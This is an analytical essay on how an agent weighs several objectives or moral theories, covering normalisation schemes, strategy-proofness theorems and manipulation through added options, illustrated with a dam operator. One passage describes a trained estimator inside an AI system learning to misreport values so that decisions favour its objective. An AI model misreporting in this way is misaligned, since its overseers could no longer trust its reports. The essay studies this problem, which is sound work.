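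Dai then applied the bargain to a single person. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed that someone unsure about morality should imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. While the size of the universe was still uncertain, the total utilitarian delegates would have traded their votes in a small universe for votes in a large one. Dai took a small universe to be the best guess of current cosmology, so if the delegates had made that deal, total utilitarianism should have had almost no influence on what Dai did next. Yet Dai still seemed to care about *astronomical waste*, the value lost when the universe's resources go unused.

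Early scaling has the same effect without any delegates. In the small world, P's multiplier is so low that the agent ignores P. All of P's expected gain of 50 came from a case that did not occur.

One of several commenters who replied to Dai doubted that a person could keep the bargain. Someone who discovered that the universe was large might be psychologically unable to make the sacrifices the bargain required, and the other side would then have no reason to keep it either. This problem matters much less for an agent whose designers can fix its multipliers in advance than it does for people.

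The same commenter thought the hypothetical bargain was unnecessary. A philanthropist who divides money between near-term and long-term causes would give more to the long-term ones on learning that the universe was large, simply because the money could now do more there. That is right, but only if the scale stays the same when the facts change. If the philanthropist rescaled after the discovery, as a narrow scheme requires, the rescaling would cancel out the larger stakes.

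Another reply was that the parliament might be a bad model of how people think, or of how they should. Dai granted this but pointed out that the difficulty isn't specific to parliaments, because an agent that doesn't let its theories trade will probably pass over options that are better according to at least one theory and no worse according to any. A different commenter argued that a parliament that decides one action at a time misses trades between present and future decisions. Deciding everything at once avoids this, but the parliament then has to plan for every way the agent's credences might change. The commenter leaned towards deciding everything at once but admitted it would be messy.

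The later essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* restates the argument and concedes that a total utilitarian may not accept it. One reason might be that nobody ever made the deal. An agent that sets its scale before it learns the facts gets a better plan for the worlds that are still possible. An agent that first considers the matter in the small world can't gain in this way. It would have to act on the policy it would have chosen earlier. Decision theorists disagree about whether rationality requires that, and no normalisation scheme can settle the question.

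Dai later raised the same problem for one of Armstrong's normalisation proposals, which divides each objective by the gap between its expected values under two policies. If an agent computes the gap while unsure how big the universe is and then learns its size, it will put almost all its effort into total utilitarianism or almost none. Armstrong suggested computing a separate gap for each possible size and dividing by the one that applies.

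Armstrong also saw that dividing by a different number in each world changes the objective, because the result is no longer a positive affine transformation of the original. The agent would then be giving an equal say to a different objective from P. In the example, winning the resource only in the large world is a hundred times as good under P as winning it only in the small one, but the adjusted version makes each gain worth 1 and so treats them as equally good.

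Armstrong thought the agent should normalise once, at a particular time, and never again. Dai objected that the agent would almost certainly come to regret the result. Armstrong thought such regret was inevitable for any scheme based on what objectives can still gain. Suppose one objective can gain 1 within the next day, but at most $10^{-10}$ after that, while another gains 1 only if somebody repeats the same action every day for ten years. Today both have a range of about 1. Rescaling two days from now would multiply the first objective's values by about ten billion. The agent could instead use some ideal moment in the past, but Armstrong considered that just another way of picking a time.

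How much an objective can achieve also depends on who pursues it. Dai compared a utilitarian who expects to control one eight-billionth of the universe with one who expects to control all of it. The utilitarian objective's range is eight billion times as large for the second person, while the range of an objective with steeply diminishing returns might be only twice or a hundred times as large. So two people with the same values but different abilities would get different scales, and AIs that learned their values from them would end up with different goals. This result is strange if the scale is meant to express what the people care about, but less so if it only divides influence over the decisions they will actually make.

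### Plans that every theory rates worse

Gustafsson argues that an agent can also go wrong by refusing to fix a scale at all. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2, and is about to read an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 0.6. They don't know which theory the argument will favour, and the choice they face afterwards depends on which one it is.

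| The argument favours | Value of going up to T1 | Value of going up to T2 | Value of going down to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| T2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Since there are only two options each time, the Borda rule and the narrow versions of range and variance normalisation all choose the option that the more credible theory ranks higher. So do My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, so the agent goes up in both cases. If T1 is true, the argument favours it with probability 0.6, so going up is worth $0.6\times5+0.4\times1=3.4$ in expectation. Going down in both cases is worth 4. The figures for T2 are the same, so the agent has followed the plan with the lower expected value whichever theory is true. The same happens for any shift in credence smaller than 0.25.

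None of this compares one theory's units with the other's. The new argument also determines which choice the agent faces, which may seem odd, but Gustafsson gives a longer version without this feature. In that version, a separate random event determines whether going up is worth 7 according to T1 and 1 according to T2, or the reverse, while going down is always worth 6 according to both. With the same shift in credence, the plan these methods recommend is worth 5.3 according to each theory, compared with 6 for always going down.

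The dam operator's weights express importance, so a new argument about ethics needn't change them. But with three objectives, a narrow scheme can go wrong in this way even if the weights stay fixed. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the agent will face one of three equally likely decisions. In each, acting raises two objectives by 1 and lowers the third by 3, and the objective that is lowered differs from decision to decision. Under the narrow scheme, any two objectives outweigh the third, so the agent acts whichever decision comes up. Each objective then has an expected loss of a third of a unit, which the agent could have avoided by doing nothing.

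Gustafsson's case against these methods rests on two principles. The first, *plan dominance*, forbids following a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value according to every theory the agent has any credence in. Under the second, *decision-tree separability*, whether an option is right doesn't depend on options that are no longer feasible. Narrow schemes violate plan dominance. An agent can satisfy it by computing the scale over all the plans available at the start, and range normalisation and the Borda rule then recommend going down. But the choice after the new argument then depends partly on options from the branch that didn't happen, which violates separability.

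A defender of normalisation should reject separability rather than plan dominance. Giving up plan dominance would mean knowingly following a plan that is worse whichever theory is true, and it's hard to see what could justify that. Rejecting separability looks easier to defend, because Gustafsson grants that an agent with a constant exchange rate between theories satisfies both principles, even if the rate is arbitrary. Suppose one agent picks a rate of one to one for no reason, and another arrives at the same rate by surveying all the plans open to it at the start. Both will make the same choices from then on. If the first agent's rate is acceptable, the fact that the second agent derived its rate from the initial plans can't be much of an objection.

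One of Gustafsson's two objections to *resolute choice* (sticking with an earlier plan) is that it would make the agent ignore new moral evidence. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that fixes only its multipliers, because its credences can still change. At a rate of one to one, the agent in the example goes down when its credence in the favoured theory rises to 0.6, but it would go up if that credence rose above 0.75.

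The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that no past moment deserves special authority over later choices. In the small world, an advocate for P could likewise complain that the large world's options are gone and should no longer reduce P's multiplier. But an agent that gave in to such complaints would be back to rescaling in each world, and P's expected gain would fall from 50 to 25.25. Before anyone knew which world was real, P's advocate would have wanted the agent to ignore the complaint.

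## When an objective gains by misreporting its values

Suppose the energy column in the dam operator's table comes from a power company and the fish column from a fisheries agency. The agency's true values for A, B, C and D are 0, 10, 100 and 5, but it can submit any numbers, and it knows how the operator will combine them. Under variance normalisation, the operator picks A, the worst option for fish, if the agency submits its true values. If the agency submits 0, 40, 100 and 40 instead, the operator picks C, the best option for fish.

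### Who could misreport

Strategic misreporting requires someone or something that supplies an objective's values and benefits when the choice favours that objective. The company and the agency are in that position, as are teams in one organisation that each specify an objective for a system they share.

A part of the agent can also gain by misreporting. Suppose a system learns to estimate how good each option is for energy, and training rewards the estimator for how much energy the dam then produces instead of for accuracy. Estimates that pull the decision towards energy earn more reward, so training strengthens them, even though nobody set out to deceive the operator. The delegates in an imagined moral parliament are a weaker example, because the person imagining them already knows what each theory values and can ignore a false report.

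If designers write down fixed objectives that everyone can read, nobody can misreport them, which is why MacAskill and colleagues can set misreporting aside for moral theories. From here on, suppose that each objective has a representative who knows its true values, submits a report, and wants the outcome that is best by those true values. The operator sets the weights, so the representatives can't misreport them.

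### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no representative can ever get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that very few rules meet this standard. Their theorem applies to any rule that

- picks a single option without using chance,
- allows representatives to have any preferences over the options, and
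- can select at least three different options, given suitable reports.

Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning it always picks one particular representative's favourite option. The theorem is usually stated for rankings, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, point out that it also holds when representatives submit numbers, so it covers range normalisation, variance normalisation and all the other schemes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, also concludes that every non-dictatorial normalisation that always picks a Pareto-optimal option is vulnerable to lying.

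The second condition leaves room for a rule that misreporting can't exploit, if the operator knows something about the shape of everyone's preferences. Suppose the options are water levels, and each of three equally weighted objectives has an ideal level and does worse the further the water is from it. If the operator picks the middle ideal, a representative whose ideal is above it can't raise the level by claiming an even higher one. With only two objectives, the weighted version of this rule picks the ideal of the objective with more weight.

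Using chance helps only a little. In 1977 Gibbard showed that if representatives submit strict rankings and the rule may pick by lottery, every strategy-proof rule is a mixture of rules that each either depend on a single representative's ranking or choose between two fixed options. If the rule must also never pick an option that is worse for everyone than some other option, only *random dictatorship* remains, which draws one objective at random and picks the option it ranks highest.

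Gibbard extended his analysis in 1978 to procedures in which each participant chooses from a finite set of moves, which need not be rankings. They could be whole-number scores from 0 to 100, for example. But as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen stress, the proof depends on the set being finite, so it doesn't cover a rule that accepts any utility function. Aanund Hylland had covered that case in 1980, proving that when representatives submit full utility functions, random dictatorship is still the only strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity, in the weak sense of picking an option that is everyone's favourite. Letting representatives report numbers instead of rankings therefore doesn't produce a better strategy-proof rule of this kind.

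Ties are also a problem, because if the randomly chosen objective likes two options equally, something else has to choose between them. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of breaking such ties preserves both efficiency and strategy-proofness, even in a much weaker form.

### What random dictatorship wastes

In the dam example, random dictatorship picks A with probability 48% and C with probability 52%. No representative gains by lying, because its report doesn't affect which objective is drawn, and if its own objective is drawn, it gets its favourite option by naming it.

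Random dictatorship can give poor results because it ignores second choices. Suppose B were worth 95 to fish instead of 10, and still 55 to energy. Random dictatorship would give energy 48 and fish 52 in expectation, so B would be better for both, but the rule would never pick it. Repeating the draw every month wouldn't help, because the results would average out at 48 and 52, while choosing B every month would give 55 and 95.

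Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure this waste in general by range-normalising everyone's utilities, adding them up, and asking what fraction of the highest possible total a rule guarantees. With three options and many voters, random dictatorship guarantees about half, and its guarantee shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ as the number of options $m$ grows. A truthful rule for three options that draws one voter and uses the numbers on that ballot guarantees more than 66%, and the limit for any truthful rule is below 94%. The rule that draws one ballot does better than random dictatorship by giving second choices some chance of winning, so it sometimes passes over an option that is everybody's favourite.

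### Reporting without knowing the other objectives

Strategy-proofness is demanding because honesty must be the best strategy whatever the others report. A representative who knows nothing about the others' reports can't tailor a lie to them, so an exaggeration that would help against some reports may hurt against others. How much a lie gains on average depends on the scheme, and we can calculate it from the voting-power argument in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

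If the rest of the compound utility treats all options alike, the chance that an objective with a small weight moves the choice from Y to X is proportional to how far it puts X above Y. Now let the representative submit a report $v$ that may differ from the true values $u$. The chance of a change depends on the report, because that is what the operator adds up, but the gain from the change depends on the true values. The expected gain is therefore proportional to

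$$\sum_{\text{pairs}}\bigl(v(X)-v(Y)\bigr)\bigl(u(X)-u(Y)\bigr)=n^2\operatorname{Cov}(v,u),$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $\operatorname{Cov}(v,u)$ is the average over options of $(v-\bar v)(u-\bar u)$, with bars for means. If a report reverses the true order of two options, that pair counts as a loss.

The covariance between the rescaled report and the true values is the product of their standard deviations and their correlation. The representative can't change the true values, so a lie helps only if it increases the standard deviation of the rescaled report by a larger factor than it reduces the correlation. Each scheme limits that standard deviation differently.

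**Variance normalization** gives every report the same standard deviation, so an objective can raise its expected gain only by raising the correlation between its report and its true values. A truthful report already has a correlation of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any report that isn't a positive affine transformation of the truth has a lower correlation, and so a lower expected gain. If the company reports A and B at 100 and C and D at 0, the report's correlation with the true energy values drops to 0.77, and the company loses 23% of its expected gain.

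Under Borda, every strict ranking of four options uses the same scores, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a representative can only decide which option gets which score. By the rearrangement inequality, the sum of the products of paired entries in two lists is largest when both lists are in the same order, so the true ranking is best.

**Range.** A report can put each option anywhere between 0 and 1. The covariance between the report $v$ and the true values $u$ equals the average of $v(x)(u(x)-\bar u)$, so the representative maximizes it by reporting every option above the true average as 1 and every option below it as 0. On a scale of 0 to 100, the company's true values average 50, so it raises B from 55 to 100 and lowers D from 45 to 0.

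**MADAM and MD.** MADAM fixes the total distance of the report from its median. Each unit of distance gains the most when it is placed on the option furthest from the true average, so the representative's best report puts all the distance on that option and rates the others as equal. Under MD, the best report also divides the options into two tied groups, and for both dam objectives one of the groups contains a single option.

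Max-mean divides by the gap between the best option and the average. The company can shrink that gap from 50 to 25 by reporting A, B and D at 100 and only C at 0. It then has no influence on the choice among A, B and D, but its opposition to C counts double. Under mean-min, it reports A at 100 and everything else at 0.

The next table gives each representative's best report and its expected gain over telling the truth. These percentages are new calculations from the dam's numbers, not published results.

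| Scheme | Best report for E (A, B, C, D) | Extra gain for E | Best report for F (A, B, C, D) | Extra gain for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | truth | 0% | truth | 0% |
| Borda | truth | 0% | truth | 0% |
| MD | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 2% | 0, 0, 100, 0 | 6% |
| Range | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 9% | 0, 0, 100, 0 | 4% |
| MADAM | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 9% | 0, 0, 100, 0 | 10% |
| Max-mean | 100, 100, 0, 100 | 98% | 0, 100, 100, 100 | 20% |
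| Mean-min | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 98% | 0, 0, 100, 0 | 20% |

The range figure for energy can be checked by multiplying each true distance from the average by the reported value and adding the results. Truthful reporting gives $50+0.55\times5-0.45\times5=50.5$ and misreporting gives $50+5=55$, which is 8.9% more. Each percentage compares two gains for the same objective, so it doesn't depend on how a unit of energy compares with a unit of fish.

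The extra gain from misreporting depends a lot on the pattern of values. For a long list of evenly spaced options, it approaches 50% under range and MADAM and 200% under max-mean and mean-min, but is zero under MD. The 9% gain at the dam is therefore not a reason to trust range normalisation in general. Under variance and Borda, the extra gain is zero for every pattern, as long as the representative's weight is small and it has no information about how the others' values differ between options.

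The result for variance isn't new. *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013), Cotton-Barratt's manuscript behind the equal-say arguments, considers a vote in which the rule rescales everyone's submitted function to the same variance, and concludes that voters should submit their true utility functions. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that the variance method resists lying when an objective doesn't know what the others will be, but adds that its own author didn't fully understand the point. The covariance formula makes the point fairly simple and shows that the Borda rule resists lying too.

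Economists separately reached a similar result for rankings. Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, require only that honesty maximise a voter's expected utility, given the voter's beliefs and assuming that everyone else is honest. A large class of rules meets this requirement if voters consider all rankings by the others equally likely. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model* (2020) studies mechanisms that assign objects to people instead of picking one option for everybody. It proves that under uniform beliefs, honesty is best in every such mechanism that treats the objects alike and meets a mild monotonicity condition.

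### When the objective has a large weight

The covariance formula describes the effect of a very small weight. At the dam, each objective has about half the total weight, and with weights that large, variance normalisation no longer makes honest reporting an objective's best strategy.

Three options and two equally weighted objectives are enough to show this. After variance normalisation, we can draw each objective's values as an arrow of fixed length in a plane. The options' directions are 120 degrees apart, and an option wins if the sum of the two arrows points within 60 degrees of its direction. The sum of two equally long arrows points halfway between them, so if the rival's arrow is equally likely to point anywhere, the sum is equally likely to point anywhere within 90 degrees of the arrow the representative reports.

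Suppose an objective's true values for three options are 100, 10 and 0. If its representative reports them truthfully, the best option wins two thirds of the time, the second-best about 20% and the worst about 14%. If it reports 100, 50 and 0 instead, the best option still wins two thirds of the time, but the second-best wins the other third, which raises the expected value from 68.6 to 70. The representative of an objective with true values of 100, 90 and 0 also does best by reporting 100, 50 and 0, which raises the expected value from 95.3 to 96.7.

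Evenly spaced values are the best report whatever the true middle value is. These are the Borda scores, so if both representatives reason this way, variance normalisation becomes the Borda rule and the operator learns nothing about strength of preference. The gains are small in these two cases, but a representative that cares only about the outcome has no reason to forgo them.

The Borda rule itself doesn't have this problem. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal Versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, considers voters whose values are independent of each other and whose beliefs treat all options alike. If the others' scores favour no option in advance, an option's chance of winning depends only on the score the voter gives it, and a higher score never lowers that chance. A false ranking only redistributes the same chances among the options, so it can't help the voter. The argument doesn't require the weight to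 be small, and Kim allows different voters to have different scores.

A rule can also make some use of strength of preference without giving voters a reason to lie. In Kim's example, two voters rank three options, and each voter's value for their middle option is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The voters also state whether that value is above or below about 0.71. The middle option gets a score of 0.85 if they say above and 0.35 if they say below. A voter exactly at the threshold is indifferent between the two answers, so everyone else prefers the true one. The expected total for both voters is 1.625, compared with about 1.583 under the Borda rule, an improvement of less than 3%.

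### Why an honest rule can't use private stakes

A rule that makes honesty the best strategy can make only limited use of strength of preference. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) shows that only dictatorships make honesty best in expectation and are also efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would give everyone at least the same expected payoff and someone more. The result assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that each person knows only their own, and that every combination of payoffs is possible. It allows people's payoffs to be correlated.

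Kikuchi and Koriyama's proof has two steps. First, a rule that is efficient in advance must maximise a weighted sum of payoffs with fixed weights. Second, unless the rule is a dictatorship, at least one person has a positive weight of no more than a half. That person never loses by reporting their best option as 1 and their worst as 0, and gains on average if the others are honest. Kikuchi and Koriyama call this *extremisation*.

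Range normalisation automatically stretches every report to the full scale, which removes the incentive to exaggerate the values at the ends but not the incentive to misreport those in between. Variance normalisation and the Borda rule avoid the theorem differently, because they ignore how much a person has at stake overall and so aren't efficient in advance. Kikuchi and Koriyama also report a result by Ehlers and colleagues (2020) which suggests that this is unavoidable. If a rule makes honesty best and meets a continuity condition, its expected outcome can change only when a person's preferences over lotteries change. Like normalisation, such a rule must therefore give the same outcome on average when all of someone's values are multiplied by ten.

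The incentive to misreport weakens the case for setting the scale before the agent learns the facts. In the earlier example with objectives P and Q, an agent that fixed its multipliers beforehand gave the resource to P in the large world and to Q in the small one. If only P's representative can tell which world is real, it will report the large one every time, because P gains from the resource in either world. P's expected gain then rises from 50 to 50.5, and Q's falls from 0.5 to 0. Setting the scale early is efficient only if the agent can check the facts that determine the stakes.

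If the agent faces the same kind of decision many times, it can limit how often a representative claims high stakes. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) showed that linking independent copies of a decision this way comes close to an efficient outcome. In the example, P's representative could say "large" in only half of the decisions, and would do best to say so when the world really was large. But the agent has to know in advance how often large worlds occur, which is difficult when nobody knows what an objective can achieve.

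### When a representative knows its rivals

In the dam example, the representatives probably know something about each other's preferences, since anyone can guess that the power company wants A and the fisheries agency wants C. A representative that also knows the other's numbers can do far better than you would expect from the percentages in the table.

The opening example shows how this works under variance normalisation. The agency wants C, but it exaggerates how much it values B and D by reporting 40 for each. This brings them closer to the middle of its scale and lowers the standard deviation of the fish column from 41.3 to 35.7. The operator then divides by a smaller number, so the gap between C and A counts for more, and C wins by 1.46 to 1.35.

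The company can respond by reporting A and B at 100 and C and D at 0. This gives up on A in order to give full support to B, the compromise that the agency has just overrated. The operator's choice then depends on which of them misreports.

| | F reports the truth | F reports 0, 40, 100, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| E reports the truth | A | C |
| E reports 100, 100, 0, 0 | C | B |

None of the four pairs of reports is stable, because in each one a representative would do better by changing its report. If both are honest, the agency gains by lying. Once it lies, the company gains by lying too and gets B. The agency then does better by returning to the truth, which gives it C, and the company then does better by returning to the truth as well, which gives it A. The operator therefore can't predict the outcome from the true values alone.

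Under the Borda rule, B wins if the rankings are honest. If the agency swaps B and D and submits the ranking C, D, B, A, the scores become 1.44 for A, 1.48 for B, 1.56 for C and 1.52 for D. C then wins, which raises the outcome's true value for fish from 10 to 100. If the agency instead put B last, with the ranking C, D, A, B, its own last choice, A, would win with a score of 1.96. The company can counter the swap by ranking B first. B then wins with a score of 1.96, and the value for energy is 55 instead of 0.

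Range normalisation picks C if both reports are true, but the company can gain by misreporting, even without knowing much. If it makes the best report for an ignorant representative, with A and B at 100 and the others at 0, B scores 0.532 and beats C at 0.52. The agency's best ignorant report puts C at 100 and everything else at 0. If both representatives exaggerate in this way, B drops to 0.48 and C wins again.

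### When a representative knows something about the options

A representative can gain by lying even if it doesn't know its rivals' numbers and knows only which options the operator will be able to choose. Suppose the operator sets the scale over all four options, but the company knows that a jammed gate has ruled out C. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, suppose also that the company's weight is small and that it knows nothing else about the other objectives.

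Under variance normalisation, the company should report A, B and D truthfully and raise C from 0 to about 67, the average of the other three. It can do this without risk because C is unavailable and can't win. The change reduces the standard deviation of the energy column from 35.5 to 20.7, so every difference among A, B and D counts 1.72 times as much, and the company's expected gain rises by 72%. Under the Borda rule, the company should rank C second, between A and B. This widens A's lead over both B and D by one point and raises the company's expected gain by 61%. Rescaling over only the available options would remove the advantage, but it would also bring back the cycles that narrow schemes can produce.

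Knowing which options are popular has a similar effect. Kim gives an example with two voters, in which the first ranks a above b above c and is almost certain that the second will put a last, voting either b, c, a or c, b, a. If the first voter is honest, b wins the Borda vote against b, c, a, and all three options tie against c, b, a. If the first voter moves b to the top, b wins in both cases. The first voter gains from this lie if it values b at more than halfway from c to a, because the lie removes the risk that c wins the tie.

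Even a vague belief that the others tend to agree with it can give an objective reason to misreport its values. Halpern, Li and Procaccia, in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, study voters who think that rankings close to their own are more likely than distant ones. If such a voter ranks a above b above c, b is likely to be a's strongest rival, so swapping b and c makes a more likely to win. They prove that the Borda rule rewards this swap when there are three options and two or more voters. Under plurality, which counts only first choices, honesty stays best for a broad class of such beliefs. Objectives are often correlated in this way. For example, the representatives of salmon and trout would each expect the other to have a similar ranking. My Favourite Option, the weighted form of plurality, would give them less reason to lie, but it ignores compromises altogether.

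For rankings, the good results require a discouraging amount of ignorance. Majumdar and Sen prove that if voters' beliefs about each other are independent but otherwise typical, dictatorship is the only deterministic rule that makes honesty best for every set of values consistent with a ranking. Halpern and colleagues call the positive results under uniform beliefs "extremely brittle", because a slight change in the beliefs can bring the impossibility back. *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Majumdar and Sen, 2021) shows that any efficient rule that makes honesty best under all positively correlated beliefs must also be a dictatorship.

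An agent with only two objectives has slightly more ways to keep them from gaining by misreporting if it may use lotteries. *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules* shows that with two voters and typical independent beliefs, some efficient rules that treat both voters alike make honest reporting each voter's best choice without being random dictatorships.

However, these theorems require honesty to be exactly optimal for every strength of preference, so a rule fails even if the best lie gains almost nothing. When beliefs are nearly symmetric, the honest report under variance normalisation is nearly optimal, because a slight change in the chances of a near-tie changes the expected gain only slightly. An operator can try to keep representatives' beliefs nearly symmetric by collecting their reports before they know which options will be available or what the other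 objectives are. That could work for a new system with many objectives, but it's much harder at a dam where everyone knows that one side wants electricity and the other wants fish.

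## Gaining influence by changing the list of options

Someone can gain influence over the decision about the dam by adding an option to the list. Every normalisation scheme computes its multipliers from that list, so a new option can change how much each objective counts. This works even if everything said about the option is true and nobody would ever choose it.

Under range normalisation, the operator picks C. Suppose the power company points out that the operator could also empty the reservoir overnight. That would generate no useful electricity and scour the riverbed, so it scores 0 on energy and −100 on fish. The range of fish scores grows from 100 to 200, so each unit of fish counts half as much, and the operator switches to A. Adding any option that scored below about −8.3 on fish would have had the same effect.

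Under variance normalisation, the operator picks A. This time the fisheries agency proposes an extra option, buying electricity to pump water uphill all day, which scores −100 on energy and 0 on fish. Adding it raises the standard deviation of the energy column from 35.5 to 67.9 and lowers that of the fish column from 41.3 to 38.7, so the operator switches to C. Even an option that scores 0 on both objectives would have been enough to cause the switch.

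Under the Borda rule, the operator initially picks B. The agency then lists a second version of C in which the gates open an hour late. This version ranks just below C on both objectives, so C gains 1 point. B ranks above the late version only on the energy objective and gains 0.48 points, so C overtakes B.

The table gives the new compound utilities of the original options, measured from each objective's worst option.

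| Scheme | Added option | A | B | C | D | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | E 0, F −100 | **0.74** | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 | C | A |
| Variance | E −100, F 0 | 1.41 | 1.23 | **2.05** | 1.09 | A | C |
| Borda | just below C for both | 1.92 | 2.48 | **2.56** | 1.48 | B | C |

The other side can sometimes counter by adding an option of its own. Under range normalisation, the agency can add the pumping option, which doubles energy's range too and makes C win again. Under the Borda rule, the company can add a slightly worse version of B, and B then beats C by 3.48 to 3.08.

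The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose a biologist who wants to protect the river discovers how much damage emptying the reservoir would do. Under range normalisation, publishing the finding halves the influence of the fish objective.

### Why every scheme has this problem

In all three cases, the operator's choice among A, B, C and D changed although no objective's values for those options had changed. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives would rule this out, because it requires the ranking of any two options to depend only on how each objective ranks those two.

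No scheme that uses strength of preference can make the choice between two options independent of the other options on the list, because two options alone don't reveal how strong a preference is. The agent would have to settle every comparison by a weighted vote, which lets the heavier of two objectives win every disagreement and, with three objectives, can lead the agent to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states the general result that no normalisation is independent of irrelevant alternatives if it always picks a Pareto-optimal option and isn't dictatorial.

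*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives an example for range normalisation. One person values three options at 1, 0 and 0, and another values them at 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option wins with a total of 4/3. If the first person valued the second option at 1/2, it would win with 3/2. That person would still prefer the first option to the second, and their ranking would change only in that they would prefer the second option to the third instead of valuing them equally.

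MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept violations of a weaker condition, *Contraction Consistency*, under which removing losing options leaves the winners the same. In their example of a manager with three job applicants, the Borda rule picks C, but if A withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40. They accept this because they prefer narrow schemes, which are easier to apply. One of their reasons is that violations matter in elections because they invite tactical voting, and moral theories can't vote tactically.

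That reply doesn't cover changes to the list. Whoever drew up the shortlist of applicants could have left A off without misrepresenting any theory. Peitler and Schlag raise a similar concern about a rule by Yves Sprumont that takes the set of relevant outcomes as given. Unless something restricts that set, a planner could choose it to support almost any decision.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* describes how a modeller can rig the result in favour of one moral theory by adding impossible outcomes that the rival theory considers extremely good or bad and the favoured theory considers nearly neutral. The commenter's intuition is that removing an impossible outcome shouldn't make much difference, but the commenter also notes that before the agent knows which outcomes are impossible, a Pareto-optimal plan has to use multipliers that don't depend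 on what turns out to be achievable. An agent that drops each option from the scale as soon as it proves impossible is therefore rescaling in response to new information, which can cause losses.

Range normalisation limits the damage. Peitler and Schlag call an option *comparable* if, for each person, some lottery over the other options is exactly as good. The lottery can differ between people, so in the dam example an option is comparable if its value in each column lies between the existing best and worst. Adding a comparable option never changes the ranges, so someone who wants to influence the result has to find an option more extreme than any on the list. Under variance or Borda, a comparable option may be enough.

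### Clones and irrelevant details

A clone is an extra option that every objective values the same, or almost the same, as an existing one. An exact copy doesn't change range normalisation, but its effect on variance normalisation depends on the option copied. Listing A twice makes C win, just as giving A twice the measure of each other option did. A still wins if any of the other three is listed twice, though listing C twice increases energy's relative influence.

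The algebra explains this. With $n$ options on the list, adding one at a distance $d$ from an objective's mean changes the variance to

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma^2+\frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\,d^2.$$

With four options, this is an increase if $d$ is more than about 1.12 standard deviations. Option A is 1.4 standard deviations from the mean for energy but 0.7 for fish. A second copy of A therefore makes energy's multiplier smaller and fish's larger, so the agency gains most by cloning its own worst option.

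Under the Borda rule, adding an exact copy of C helps C much less than adding the late version did, because C only ties with the copy. The agency would need 23 exact copies to make C win, but only one copy that is slightly worse on both objectives. A test that uses only exact copies can therefore miss most of the problem.

Armstrong compares five schemes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* using three tests. The first is whether an objective and its exact reverse get the same multiplier. The second is whether removing an exact clone of an option changes anything. In the third, the agent could be in one of several worlds, two of which differ only in a detail that affects no objective. A scheme passes this test if merging those two worlds changes nothing.

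| Scheme | Reversal of sign | Clones | Indistinguishable worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | pass | pass | pass |
| Max-mean | fail | fail | pass |
| Mean-min | fail | fail | pass |
| Variance | pass | fail | fail |
| MD | pass | fail | fail |

Range normalisation, which Armstrong calls the dumbest of the five, is the only one that passes all three tests.

For the third test, suppose the operator writes a single plan for dry and wet spells, which are equally likely. The operator's choice affects only energy in a dry spell and only fish in a wet spell, and the values have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both cases. If every plan counts equally, a plan's expected energy and its expected value for fish each have a standard deviation of $\sigma/2$.

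Suppose that a heron stands on the dam in half of all wet spells. The heron affects neither objective, but a plan can now give one instruction for wet spells with a heron and another for those without. In many plans, a good choice in one case partly cancels a bad choice in the other, so the standard deviation for fish falls to $\sigma/(2\sqrt2)$ and variance normalisation raises the fish multiplier by 41%. If wet spells were divided into a hundred equally likely cases in this way, the multiplier would be ten times as large as with no division. The best, worst and average values of a plan stay the same, so the first three schemes in the table pass.

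Armstrong considers this a big worry. We would have to ask whether the colour of the ink in a proposal, or the height of the next animal we see, affects the balance between our values. An option measure can avoid the problem by giving no weight to plans that depend on such details, but somebody has to know in advance that those details don't matter.

### When nobody knows what is achievable

None of the three tests adds an extreme option that nobody would choose, so range normalisation's perfect record is less impressive than it looks. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objects that range normalisation lets extremely remote possibilities determine how the agent behaves. Armstrong replies that he takes the range over the expected results of policies the agent could follow, which is less silly than taking it over everything that could conceivably happen. This would keep impossible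 outcomes off the scale, but only if the agent already knows the best and worst it could do.

An objective's best and worst values are the hardest to estimate. An agent that has tried only some of its options may not have seen the full range, so range scaling gives too much influence to any objective whose extremes it hasn't found yet. The objective then loses influence as the agent finds them. If the objective's representative controls where the agent looks, it has a reason to steer the search away from the objective's worst outcomes.

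Another commenter points out that going through every possible policy is often impractical, and that where it is practical, an adversary can exploit it by controlling which policies the agent considers (*adversarial enumeration*). The commenter therefore wants a scheme that an agent can apply by sampling policies, and thinks some form of variance is probably best.

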